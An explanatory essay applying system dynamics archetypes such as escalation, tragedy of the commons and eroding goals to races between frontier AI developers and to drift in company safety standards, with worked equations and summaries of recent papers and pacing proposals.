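# System dynamics archetypes applied to AI races and safety drift at AI companies

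## Feedback loops, delays and the system archetypes

System archetypes are a small set of feedback patterns that recur in companies, markets and governments, each with its own typical course of events. They come from system dynamics, the study of how feedback, accumulation and delay shape a system's behaviour over time. Peter Senge, a management scholar at MIT, popularised them in *The Fifth Discipline* (1990), and in 2006 Karen Marais, Joseph Saleh and Nancy Leveson adapted them to explain how organisations drift into accidents. In an archetype, people can all make sensible decisions with the information they have and still produce a result that none of them wanted.

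AI development looks like a good candidate for this kind of analysis. Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, compete hard with one another. Critics fear that this competition leads to safety drift, a gradual move towards higher risk through many small decisions, none of which looks dangerous alone. However, few published works apply the archetypes to AI by name. Some authors draw their own feedback loops about AI. In other cases, the loop is only an interpretation of facts collected for another purpose, which can fit the facts and still be wrong.

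### Loops, delays and diagrams

In a reinforcing loop, a change leads to more change in the same direction. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, draws one for AI research. A higher score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which merges many benchmarks into one scale, means that AI can do more research labour. More labour increases total research effort, which raises the score again. A reinforcing loop can also drive a decline, as in a bank run, and it need not speed up. If each gain in capability produces a smaller one, the loop is still reinforcing but growth slows. Davidson asks whether the research loop is strong enough to accelerate even with a fixed supply of computing power, which the loop diagram alone doesn't show.

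A balancing loop counteracts change and moves a quantity towards a goal or limit. With a thermostat, for example, the boiler works harder when the room is colder, which brings the room closer to the set temperature.

A delay is the time between an action and its visible effect, and it can hide the link between them. Much of the harm from delays occurs in balancing loops. Someone under a cold shower turns the tap towards hot, feels no change, turns it further, and ten seconds later finds the water too hot. The correction was in the right direction but too large, because thead​justment continued before the first turn had taken effect.

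A causal loop diagram uses arrows to show how variables affect one another. A plus sign on an arrow means that the two variables move in the same direction, other things being equal, and a minus sign means that they move in opposite directions. (Some diagrams use "s" and "o", for "same" and "opposite".) Two short strokes across an arrow mark a delay. A loop is reinforcing if it has an even number of minus signs, including zero, and balancing if it has an odd number. For example, if more capable AI does more harm (+), more harm causes more public anger (+), more anger brings more regulation (+), and more regulation holds capability back (−), the loop has one minus sign. It is therefore balancing, and a rise in capability leads to regulation that counteracts the rise.

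### From Forrester's factories to Senge's archetypes

The engineer Jay Forrester joined MIT's management school in 1956. Managers at General Electric could not explain why employment at their Kentucky appliance plants rose and fell in a three-year cycle, since the business cycle did not account for it. Forrester calculated the effects of the company's hiring and layoff rules by hand and showed that the rules produced the swings. The method moved from hand calculation to computer models, and Forrester described it in *Industrial Dynamics* (1961).

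In 1970 the Club of Rome, a group worried about population growth and finite resources, asked whether system dynamics could help. Forrester sketched a model of the world economy on the flight home. The best-known product of that line of work is *The Limits to Growth* (1972), by Donella Meadows, Dennis Meadows, Jørgen Randers and William Behrens. It simulated a world with growing population and capital but finite resources, and found collapse during the 21st century under a wide range of assumptions. *The System Archetypes* (Braun, 2002) traces the first archetype on the usual list to that book. When Senge presented the archetypes to managers in 1990, he used the feedback loops without the equations.

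Braun counts ten archetypes. Seven of them bear on AI:

- Limits to growth: growth strengthens a constraint that then slows it.
- Escalation: two parties each treat the other's move as a threat and answer it with a bigger one.
- Success to the successful: the party that is ahead attracts more resources and so pulls further ahead.
- Tragedy of the commons: each user gains by taking more of a shared resource, until the resource gives out.
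- Eroding goals: an organisation that misses its target lowers the target.
- Shifting the burden: a quick measure relieves the symptom, and the pressure to remove the cause goes with it.
- Fixes that fail: a fix works at first, and its side effects later bring the problem back.

### Limits to growth

The first of these joins a reinforcing loop to a balancing loop. Effort produces results, which encourage more effort. The results also trigger a slowing action that reduces them, and the strength of that action depends on a limiting condition. Far from the limit, the reinforcing loop dominates and growth may look exponential. As the limit approaches, the same effort yields less. In Braun's account, growth then flattens, stops and reverses, even if the effort continues.

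America Online, the worked example, charged customers by the minute while competitors charged a flat rate for internet access. To win back market share, it distributed huge numbers of CDs across the country that made signing up easy. Demand then overwhelmed the company's technical capacity. New subscribers could not get decent service, and existing ones left in large numbers. More marketing would have made things worse. Braun advises working on the limit instead of pushing harder on growth, and comparing early on how long the growth takes to double with how long the limit takes to move.

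That advice assumes that growth is good. People who want to slow AI down need to create a limit. *Systems Dynamics Model for Pausing AI* (WillPetillo, lwen2027 and colleagues, 2026), a project for the AI Safety Camp research programme, models regulation as that limit. In its reinforcing loop, each advance in capability brings better tools and more investment, which bring further advances. In its balancing loop, advancing capability causes present harm and raises the risk of losing control of AI. Both increase public grievance, which leads to regulation that limits capability. Together the two loops match the limits to growth archetype, although the paper does not use that name.

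In the full model, safety research benefits from better AI tools but competes with the growing power of the systems it studies. Activists speed up the regulation that follows harm, while vested interests obstruct it. The model also includes a regulatory capture loop, in which fast development makes the economy dependent on AI, this dependence funds lobbying against a pause, and the lobbying allows development to stay fast. Every variable is on a scale from 0 to 1, where a capability of 1 means full artificial general intelligence. Smooth variables are less suited to scandals, which arrive suddenly and at irregular intervals but which the model represents as a steady "incident rate".

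### One diagram, three futures

The clearest result comes from a much smaller side model by WillPetillo and colleagues, which has only a growing capacity and a limiter. How capacity grows depends on the rate at which the gap between capacity and limiter turns into more limiter, divided by the rate at which capacity accelerates. If this ratio is below 1, capacity keeps growing exponentially. At 1 it grows linearly, and above 1 it levels off. Everything else, such as the starting capacity, changes only the timing and the height of the plateau.

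The post states this rule in words. The following pair of equations is a reconstruction that reproduces it, with C for capability and L for the limiter:

dC/dt = a(C − L)

dL/dt = b(C − L)

Capability grows at rate aG, where G is the gap between capability and the limiter, and the limiter grows at rate bG. The gap therefore changes at rate dG/dt = (a − b)G. It widens exponentially if a is larger than b, stays constant if they are equal, and closes if b is larger.

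Suppose the gap starts at 1 and a = 0.5. With b = 0.25, the gap grows as e^(0.25t) and capability rises by 2(e^(0.25t) − 1), which has no ceiling. With b = 0.5, the gap stays at 1 and capability rises by 0.5 per unit of time indefinitely. With b = 0.75, the gap shrinks as e^(−0.25t) and capability rises by 2(1 − e^(−0.25t)), which approaches 2. The limiter's rise approaches 3, enough to close the starting gap of 1.

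| Time | Rise in capability, b = 0.25 | Rise in capability, b = 0.5 | Rise in capability, b = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| 2 | 1.30 | 1.00 | 0.79 |
| 5 | 4.98 | 2.50 | 1.43 |
| 10 | 22.4 | 5.0 | 1.84 |
| 20 | 295 | 10 | 1.99 |

All three columns come from the same diagram, with the same arrows and signs, and differ only in the strength of one link. A diagram without measured strengths therefore predicts very little, because it is compatible with runaway growth, steady growth and no further growth. Early data are of limited help in telling these cases apart. At time 1 the three paths are close enough for modest measurement error to hide the differences, although by time 20 the largest rise is almost 150 times the smallest.

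The ratio rule holds only for a limiter that reacts at once. If L instead responds to the gap as it stood some time earlier, the gap levels off only if the delay is shorter than arccos(a/b)/√(b² − a²), which is about 1.5 units of time for a = 0.5 and b = 0.75. With a longer delay the gap never settles, even though b is still larger than a, because the corrections come too late, as they did in the shower. With the limiter frozen, the gap would double in about 1.4 units, so a limiter of this strength can lag by roughly one doubling time and still level off the gap.

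On the paper's map, the path from an advance in AI to a binding rule has many steps, and each loses some force and adds some delay. The paper therefore favors anything that shortens the path. It suggests that a transparency bill such as the AI Risk Evaluation Act, which may look too mild to matter, could be important if it helps a government respond faster to an incident. It puts even more weight on gain, where a step passes on more force than it receives, as when politicians act before the public demands it. In the two equations, gain would raise b. Those equations leave out lobbying, and L never falls while a gap remains, so regulators fare better in the small model than in the large one.

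### The dispute over diagrams without numbers

System dynamicists have argued over this kind of problem for decades. Jack Homer, who took part in the debate, gives a short history in the System Dynamics Society's *Models, Maps, and Levels of Evidence*. In the early 1980s, Eric Wolstenholme and others asserted that one might infer a system's behaviour from a qualitative map. Some readers of Senge's book later concluded that they could match a problem to an archetype and go straight to the solution without simulation. Forrester disagreed. In a 1992 interview with the *McKinsey Quarterly*, he said that systems thinking gets people "less than 5 percent" of the way to a real understanding of systems, and that rigorous modelling and simulation make up the rest. The basic category was also hard to define. John Sterman, another MIT modeller, reportedly told a conference in 1993 that he did not know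 what a generic structure was but knew one when he saw it.

The modeller Coyle made the best case for the diagrams. In *Qualitative Modelling in System Dynamics* (1999), a keynote address to the System Dynamics Society, Coyle asked what the "wise limits of quantification" might be. Traditionally, the field held that only a fully quantified model could support policy advice. In a paper the following year, Coyle asked whether some situations are so uncertain that a quantified model adds nothing to a diagram. Homer and Oliva (2001), in *Maps and models in system dynamics*, replied that simulation nearly always adds value. Coyle (2001), in *Rejoinder to Homer and Oliva*, then wrote that the two sides agreed on a good deal and differed mostly over how much quantification adds to a diagram.

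The three futures support both positions. It took two equations to find that the ratio of b to a decides the outcome, and the diagram alone could not have shown this, which supports Homer and Oliva. But simulation only identifies the quantity to measure. A modeller who wants to use the result still has to supply a value for b, and for AI regulation that value is a guess, which was Coyle's worry.

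The plus and minus signs can also mislead. A plus sign on the arrow from gap to limiter suggests that a smaller gap means a smaller limiter. In the equations, a smaller gap only makes the limiter grow more slowly, because the limiter, L, is a stock, a quantity that accumulates like water in a bath and falls only when something drains it. Causal loop diagrams do not usually distinguish stocks from the flows that fill them, so a reader who interprets the signs correctly can still predict the wrong behaviour.

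People who teach the archetypes concede part of this. Braun warns that the archetypes are rarely sufficient models, because a generic loop leaves out variables specific to the organisation that a manager needs in order to tell where to intervene. Wolstenholme's *Using generic system archetypes to support thinking and modelling* (2004), written when he won the society's Forrester Award, answers challenges from other system dynamicists and describes practical work with generic archetypes. The matter was still open twenty years later, when Clancy and Zaini found "significant tensions" over whether qualitative loop diagrams belong to system dynamics at all.

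WillPetillo and colleagues anticipated a related criticism, that exact numbers make poorly understood ideas look settled. They reply that the work had the opposite effect on them. Having to make their assumptions precise enough to calculate with made them uncomfortable with ones they had not noticed before, and they became aware of more things they did not know. They consider the explicit causal structure their main product and use the simulation output mostly to check its consistency.

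This is a convincing account of what modelling does for the modeller, but it is less useful to anyone who wants to rely on the output. WillPetillo and colleagues let their sense of a plausible outcome constrain the model, and they reconsider its logic when a run looks implausible. A model built this way will tend to produce the results its builders expect. One standard safeguard is sensitivity analysis, varying the parameters across reasonable ranges to see whether the conclusions hold. WillPetillo and colleagues did not run one, citing limits of time and tools, but they call it the natural next step.

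### Physical limits and falling loss

Unlike regulation, which people would have to create, chips and electricity are limits that already exist, and some data on them are available. *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026), a set of slides from the International Energy Agency, reports that capital spending by just five technology companies now exceeds global investment in oil and gas production, and that electricity demand from data centres grew by almost 20% in 2025. Yet the agency's central outlook for 2030 has hardly changed since 2025, because bottlenecks in energy and technology supply constrain it. The agency says these bottlenecks include grid connections, new transmission lines, transformers, gas turbines, memory and advanced chip packaging.

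The IEA's account contains the parts of limits to growth, although the agency draws no loops, and Braun's two numbers are available. At 20% a year, demand doubles in just under four years. The newsletter *The IEA Weighs in* gives the agency's lead times as one to two years for high-end memory, two to three for transformers and five for gas turbines. At that growth rate, demand would double before a turbine ordered today arrived. Manufacturers are also cautious about adding factories. Developers are looking for ways round the limit. Eco-Business' *AI’s energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions* reports that gas turbine orders for data centres rose 70% in 2025, and that some American developers generate their own power on site because the grid connection takes too long.

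Despite the bottlenecks, the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* still projects that data centre consumption will double by 2030 and that the AI-focused part will triple. The bottlenecks make faster scenarios less likely in the near term, but the effect could reverse after 2030. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* raises the possibility that money now going into relieving the shortages will allow demand to rise above the present forecast.

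Over the same months, pretraining loss, one measure of AI progress, began to fall much faster. Pretraining loss is the error a model makes in predicting unseen text after the first stage of its training, so lower is better. In November 2026 OpenAI published this figure for 13 of its models since GPT-3.5, measured on a fixed sample of its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for the evaluation organisation METR, fitted two straight lines to the data, with a break in February 2026. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until the break and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast.

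Loss can fall faster even while hardware is in short supply. The IEA is describing how fast companies can add data centres, but loss also depends on how well they use the ones they have. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on combinations of public datasets and model recipes from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient over that period, and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. The experiment was tiny by frontier standards, but it shows how capability can rise without a matching rise in computing power.

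Hardware may still matter indirectly. Some improvements to algorithms help only in very large training runs, so a shortage of computing power could slow algorithmic progress too. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) judges this slowdown to be small, based on a guess about how companies measure their algorithmic progress.

In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) offers a less dramatic explanation for the acceleration, arguing that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, fixed the problem around March 2026, and then applied two years of accumulated research and spare computing power in quick succession. The earlier data fit this explanation, since pretraining hardly improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). Mowshowitz also passes on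 the philosopher Toby Ord's worry that the curve's shape is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz thinks this is unlikely, but adds that OpenAI admits the test sample is small.

Loss measures only part of capability. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that it excludes reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches a model to solve problems and write code. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, highlights that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. METR has since acknowledged that the 2026 break does not appear in two broader capability indexes, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). No one knows how low loss can go, which is one of several drawbacks listed in *Analysis of limiting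 pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026). This is a problem for anyone applying the limits to growth archetype, which first requires knowing the distance to the limit.

In gw's account, a limit was removed and pent-up growth followed. If so, the fall in loss should slow once the backlog runs out. The rival account is that a reinforcing loop has grown stronger, with AI doing more of the research that improves AI. In that case, loss should keep falling at the same pace or faster until something else runs short. Davidson, who moved towards the second account in November 2026, still thinks computing power could be what runs short.

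## Races between developers and the concentration of AI power

Shortages of chips and electricity slow every developer, but developers also speed up or slow down in response to one another. The escalation archetype describes this. Suppose companies A and B each want to be at least level with the other. When B releases a better model, A falls behind, works harder and catches up. This is a balancing loop, because A's effort closes the gap that prompted it. B has its own balancing loop. But A improves its position only by worsening B's, so whenever A catches up, B has a reason to work harder. Together, the two balancing loops form a reinforcing loop, so both companies can end up racing even if each only wants to stay level.

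The British physicist Lewis Richardson put this into equations for arms races. In symmetric form, with x and y for the two sides' levels of armament, they are:

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = kx − ay + g

Here k is how strongly each side reacts to the other's arms, a is how strongly the cost of its own arms holds it back, and g is everything that would make it arm even without a rival. If the two sides start with equal arms, they stay equal, and the two equations reduce to dx/dt = (k − a)x + g. With a = 1 and g = 1, both sides level off at g/(a − k) = 5 if k = 0.8, but grow without limit if k = 1.2. As with the limiter on AI, the two cases would be hard to tell apart from early data.

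Halving g lowers the plateau from 5 to 2.5, but does not prevent runaway growth if k is larger than a. Subtracting one equation from the other shows that any gap between the sides shrinks at rate a + k, whether or not the total grows without limit. Racers who react strongly to each other should therefore stay close together.

For AI companies, x and y could stand for the effort each puts into making its models more capable. People inside the companies describe something like a high k. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic rather than contribute to what he sees as a race with OpenAI towards systems that may be impossible to control. His account is testimony about pressure, not a measurement of k, and a company with a high g would also hurry. We could tell the two apart by seeing whether a company slows down when its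 rival does.

Governments reason in a similar way. Axios quoted US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." A model of the international race to artificial general intelligence (AGI) by the research organisation RAND suggests that incentives will continue to favour acceleration. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models two competing states. In its model, the chance that AGI is safe rises from near zero towards certainty with the time spent on safety research, so a state that hurries to be first gives up some safety.

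But Bessent's argument describes escalation only if China also reacts to the United States. If China would go at full speed whatever the Americans did, the United States would face outside pressure, but there would be no feedback loop. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues instead that racing makes opponents more likely to race, so a country that speeds up helps create the threat it fears. The paper also rejects the idea that the race is a prisoner's dilemma, in which racing is each side's best choice whatever the other does. If each side would rather hold back as long as the other does, reliable ways to verify that both are holding back might be enough to stop the race.

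### A race in the laboratory

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, studied how people behave in a race of this kind. They paired participants recruited online and told each to act as a company developing a technology against a competitor. In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Choosing Safe moved a player forward one step, and choosing Unsafe moved them one and a half. Unsafe also earned more points per round, 2.4 against a Safe rival and 2 against an Unsafe one, compared with 1 and 0.6 for Safe.

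The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round. Whoever had gone furthest won 100 points, but a winner who had played Unsafe could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the task. The chance of a setback rose with the share of Unsafe choices, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

Fernández Domingos and Han had registered their main predictions in advance. They expected participants to play Unsafe less often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and they expected that a participant's general attitude to risk would predict Unsafe choices. The data supported neither prediction.

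They then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. The most robust predictor of Unsafe play was the rival's previous move. For a participant who was level with the rival and had just played Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe next were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just played Unsafe. The evidence on falling behind is weaker, despite the paper's title. When both players had just played Safe, participants who were ahead played Unsafe less often, but this result was barely significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113).

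In Richardson's terms, the experiment suggests that k is above zero, at least for strangers in an online game. It can't show whether k is larger than a, which determines whether the race levels off or runs away. It also can't show that the rival's Unsafe move caused the response, because Fernández Domingos and Han varied only the maximum risk. Pairing people with a computer that plays a fixed sequence of moves would test this better.

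The result may not apply to companies. Players saw every move their rival made, whereas a company often can't see which safety work a competitor has skipped. Companies also face regulators and several rivals at once, and have reputations to protect. But the game does show that players can match a rival's risks without having a taste for risk, so replacing reckless executives with careful ones might not end a race.

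### Private gain and shared damage

In the game, only the player who took the risk could suffer from it, and two players who both chose Unsafe earned more per round than two who both chose Safe. With AI, people fear that the damage would reach everyone. This is a tragedy of the commons. On a shared pasture, a herder keeps all the profit from an extra cow, while all the herders share the loss of grass. A company that speeds up keeps the commercial gain, while everyone shares the added risk of a catastrophe. Herders get some warning of overgrazing because their cows get thinner, but a safety margin can shrink for years without any company's revenue falling.

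*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Speed raises a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, and safety lowers the chance of "doom". If more firms share the same total resources, more of the total goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous. In markets above a critical size, firms keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them.

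An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose safe AGI is worth 10 to the firm that gets there first, doom is worth −30 to every firm, and the probability of doom is 40%. Getting there first is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 30 = −6, so a firm with no rivals wouldn't try. Now suppose two rivals are going ahead anyway. A firm that stays out still faces the danger but has no chance of the prize, so its expected payoff is −12. If it joins, a one-in-three chance of winning adds 2, which brings the total to −10. Joining is the better choice unless it raises the probability of doom by more than six percentage points. Dziuda gives the same reasoning in a summary by UChicago Harris (2026): a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well take part and hope to win.

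A new competitor can also lower risk in this model if it is cautious. A public project that put safety before speed would offer a safer route to AGI and encourage private firms to take more care. Giving firms more resources always brings AGI closer, but below the critical market size it also makes AGI safer, because firms can work on both speed and safety. In markets below that size, limiting everyone's computing power could therefore delay AGI but make it less safe.

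AI companies hurry both because they are competing for a prize and because each counts only its own share of the danger. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) tries to separate these two causes, though it does not use the archetypes' names. Its model covers the period between AI that automates machine learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Three racing companies get through this period in 18 months, with a 75% probability of catastrophe. Under a common rule on how much computing power goes into research, they take 69 months and the probability falls to about 4%. Gan attributes 65% of this difference in risk to the contest for the prize and the rest to the second cause. If the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead, the contest accounts for 44% of the difference.

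The split is less informative than it looks. Gan takes two inputs, the 18 months and the 75%, from a scenario by forecasters at the AI Futures Project. Gan then sets the strength of the contest to whatever value makes the companies put half of their computing power into research, so the contest accounts for whatever the other forces can't.

The two models also differ on what happens if one company holds back. According to the UChicago Harris summary, competitors should respond to a credible commitment by slowing down too. In Gan's model, they slow down only partly, and the industry gets much less safety than it would if the same rule applied to every company. The difference matters for Anthropic because its strategy depends partly on others following its example.

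Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, raises the more basic objection that people can race even when going fast isn't in their own selfish interest. Grace imagines cities hurrying to pull wooden horses through their gates before their enemies do, without knowing whether the horses contain treasure or soldiers. Other cities doing it is a poor reason to join in. Yet people cite the AI race to justify imposing risks on others, and to dismiss coordination because rivals supposedly have too much to gain from winning. Richardson's equations don't answer this objection, because they describe how rivals react, not whether reacting is wise. Richardson himself said that they show what people would do if they did not stop to think.

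The invented example shows that Grace and a defender of racing would disagree about how much danger one more racer adds. If soldiers from any one horse would sack every city, keeping one gate shut offers little protection, and joining can make sense on selfish grounds. But if the extra firm raised the probability of doom from 40% to 50%, joining would be worth about −13 and staying out would be better. The argument that "they'll do it anyway" therefore depends on the size of the added danger, which is probably larger for a leading company than for most.

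### Attempts to change the rules

Firms that would all prefer a slower race should welcome a rule that binds everyone. In July 2026, employees of the leading companies asked for the means to make such a rule possible in *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter with 1,386 signatories. The letter describes "intense competitive pressure" on companies and countries not to slow down alone. It requests US government support for an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development, but does not call for an immediate slowdown. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had helped shape the wording.

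Anthropic's chief executive went further in September, proposing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that every frontier developer give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have (Amodei, 2026). He also committed Anthropic to doing so. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, and their governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian states. The evaluators could weaken escalation directly, because a company that knows what its rivals are doing has less reason to assume the worst.

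Later that month, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary pact that calls for outside evaluators and oversight by independent boards (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Gan points out that the accord sets no penalties and no limit on speed. Its audits might make development safer, but each company gains as much as before from going faster.

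In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined legislation that includes mandatory risk assessments, independent audits and a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company can use a new model to develop the next one. The government could also block training or releases, according to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026).

The essay also defends what Amodei calls the "Race to the Top", in which companies copy one another's safety practices to attract staff and customers. This would be the escalation archetype with companies competing on safety instead of speed. Amodei's evidence comes from recruiting. He says that when a few candidates tell a rival they chose Anthropic because of a particular practice, the rival becomes much more interested in it. This is plausible for practices that are visible and fairly easy to adopt, but less so for slowing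 down, which means giving up what the company is competing for. Amodei concedes that the strategy works best for the company in the lead and that being in the lead also speeds up the field.

Some critics think the plan would achieve too little. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, ran the waiting period through the AI Futures Project's model and found that it would delay superintelligence by about four months, whereas Amodei had hoped to gain "an extra year or two". Companies would continue their research during the wait with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years. America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so Lifland wants a pause in AI research and development as soon as possible,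 followed by a serious attempt at an international deal.

Other critics distrust the companies behind the proposals. The White House adviser David Sacks called the November plan "regulatory capture" because large companies can absorb its fixed costs but start-ups can't. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) notes that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei called for a slowdown, and asks whether the industry should police itself at all. The New York legislator Alex Bores pointed out that OpenAI had worked to weaken or defeat state proposals for mandatory audits, as Axios reported.

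It is reasonable to suspect self-interest, but self-interest alone doesn't count against Amodei's plan. Bueno de Mesquita told UChicago Harris that firms may support regulation because common constraints reduce the pressure to sacrifice safety. A company stuck in a race and a company protecting its lead would both ask for rules, so the details of the rules are more revealing than the motive. A waiting period hurts the company with the newest model most, while the fixed costs of an audit burden small firms most. The plan includes both. VandeHei and Allen noted that there were still no new laws by early December.

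### Does the leader pull away?

Sacks's complaint describes the "success to the successful" archetype, in which being ahead brings a company more resources. Suppose the leader has a share s of the resources and its share in the next period is s²/(s² + (1 − s)²). A leader with 60% then gets 69% in the next period and about 84% in the one after. If the formula used square roots instead of squares, the leader's share would fall from 60% to 55% in the next period.

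| Period | Share with squares | Share with no exponent | Share with square roots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 1 | 69% | 60% | 55% |
| 2 | 84% | 60% | 53% |
| 3 | 96% | 60% | 51% |

The leader pulls away only if an advantage in resources produces a more than proportional advantage in the next round.

*Winner Takes All?* (2026) draws the loops for AI companies without using the archetype's name. Better models bring in revenue and investment, which pay for the computing power to build still better models. Customers' use of a model produces data that improve the next one, and AI that writes code speeds up work on its successor. Shortages of computing power, the difficulty of testing stronger models, copying by rivals and customers' preference for cheaper models all work against the leader. In May 2026, the article concluded that these forces were mostly keeping the leader from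 pulling away and that the market was an oligopoly whose members repeatedly overtake one another. It rates each loop as strong or weak by judgement and gives little data.

The limited data mostly fit that verdict. *Winner Takes All?* treats Google's commitment of up to $40 billion to Anthropic as a strengthening of the capital loop. But it also describes Google as wanting Anthropic to keep pace with OpenAI and xAI in training scale, and money that helps a company keep up is closer to the square-root case. In September, Karpf wrote that Anthropic had been profitable for two quarters in a row and was beating OpenAI. Anthropic's leaked prospectus laid out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion, while OpenAI was reportedly raising money at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, according to Basu. The first figure is an ambition and the second an asking price, so they are weak evidence of actual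 shares. Still, OpenAI launched ChatGPT in 2022, and a strong success-to-the-successful loop should have kept it comfortably ahead.

Amodei describes American frontier developers as "rarely more than a few months apart" (quoted in Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Richardson's equations predict such small gaps. But if progress is speeding up, a lead that stays small in months can still grow in capability. In Gan's calibration, AI takes about 15 of the 18 months to get halfway up the capability scale, so a company three months behind would be only about halfway up when the leader reaches the top.

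The acceleration in that model comes from AI doing more of the research. Axios reported that in June 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's code. OpenAI later announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". But research also involves choosing experiments and interpreting the results, as well as writing code. If every company gets a similar boost from its own models, they all speed up and their shares stay the same. *Winner Takes All?* puts the tipping point at the moment when a model can design, run and interpret its own experiments, because the leader could then improve faster than rivals can copy.

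A rival can copy a model in two main ways. It can download and adapt the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, if the developer has published them. Or it can train its own model on the outputs of a stronger one, which is called distillation. Axios reported in the summer that China's open-weight models were closing the gap. *Winner Takes All?* had judged in May that copying was getting harder, because the refinements that companies make after initial training leak out more slowly. Withholding models would make copying harder still, because rivals can't distil a model that they can't use. Many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic believe that their companies' strongest internal models can no longer be safely released, according to VandeHei and Allen.

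Anthropic has called for a crackdown on "industrial-scale distillation operations" while saying that it never advocated a ban on open-weight models, as Willison (2026) noted. Such a crackdown would help the leading companies stay ahead, but its effect on the race is less clear, because with less copying fewer companies would race but each would have more to gain from winning. Gan finds that if every company published its discoveries immediately, none could get ahead and all would slow to the pace they would keep under a common rule. Real releases are late and incomplete, though, and they bring in new competitors. More competitors raise the risk in the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues.

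## How safety standards weaken inside AI companies

The effect of race pressure on safety depends partly on what happens to a company's own standards. In the eroding goals archetype, an organisation that falls short of a target can close the gap by improving, which is slow and expensive, or by quickly lowering the target. Both responses are balancing loops that shrink the gap, so anyone who watches only the gap can't tell which one is happening.

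Suppose a company scores its safety out of 100. Staff close the gap between performance P and the standard S over about a year, while commercial pressure removes 10 points a year:

dP/dt = (S − P) − 10

With S fixed at 100, performance settles at 90, where the improvement exactly offsets the pressure. Now let the standard drift towards performance over four years, which makes it a floating goal:

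dS/dt = (P − S)/4

The gap then settles at 8 instead of 10, but the standard and performance both fall by 2 points a year.

| Year | Standard | Performance | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 90 | 10 |
| 1 | 97.7 | 89.1 | 8.6 |
| 3 | 93.6 | 85.6 | 8.0 |
| 5 | 89.6 | 81.6 | 8.0 |
| 10 | 79.6 | 71.6 | 8.0 |

A board that saw only the last column would think that safety had improved. Faster drift makes the column look even better. If the standard adjusts over one year instead of four, the gap is only 5, but both lines fall by 5 points a year. If the pressure stopped after ten years, a company with a fixed standard would climb back to 100, while the company with the floating goal would close its gap at 78 and see no reason to go further.

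### Archetypes drawn from accidents

Marais, Saleh and Leveson (2006), in *Archetypes for organizational safety*, used loops like these to explain how separate decisions in different parts of an organisation can combine to cause an accident. They intended the archetypes for investigating past accidents and spotting new risks. Marais and Leveson also gave a practical motive in an earlier conference paper, *Archetypes for Organisational Safety*. They recalled that a model of the Walkerton *E. coli* outbreak took a long time to build because it was hard to tell which variables mattered. Ready-made loops would give investigators a faster start.

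The 2006 abstract counts six archetypes, while a safety column, Leemann (2009), in *SYSTEMS THINKING*, lists eight headings from the paper, on these subjects:

- safety practices that stagnate while technology advances
- decreasing safety consciousness
- eroding safety goals
- complacency
- safety fixes with unintended side effects
- fixing symptoms and leaving the root causes in place
- reporting schemes with badly designed incentives
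- bureaucracy that feeds on itself

The two counts agree if complacency and reporting schemes are special cases of other archetypes. The conference paper places complacency under eroding safety, and Marais's doctoral thesis, *A New Approach to Risk Analysis* (2005), treats reporting schemes as a form of fixing symptoms.

The evidence consists of examples from NASA's crewed space programme and from industry. These examples illustrate the loops but don't test them statistically, so we can't tell from them how many organisations have the same loops and never have an accident.

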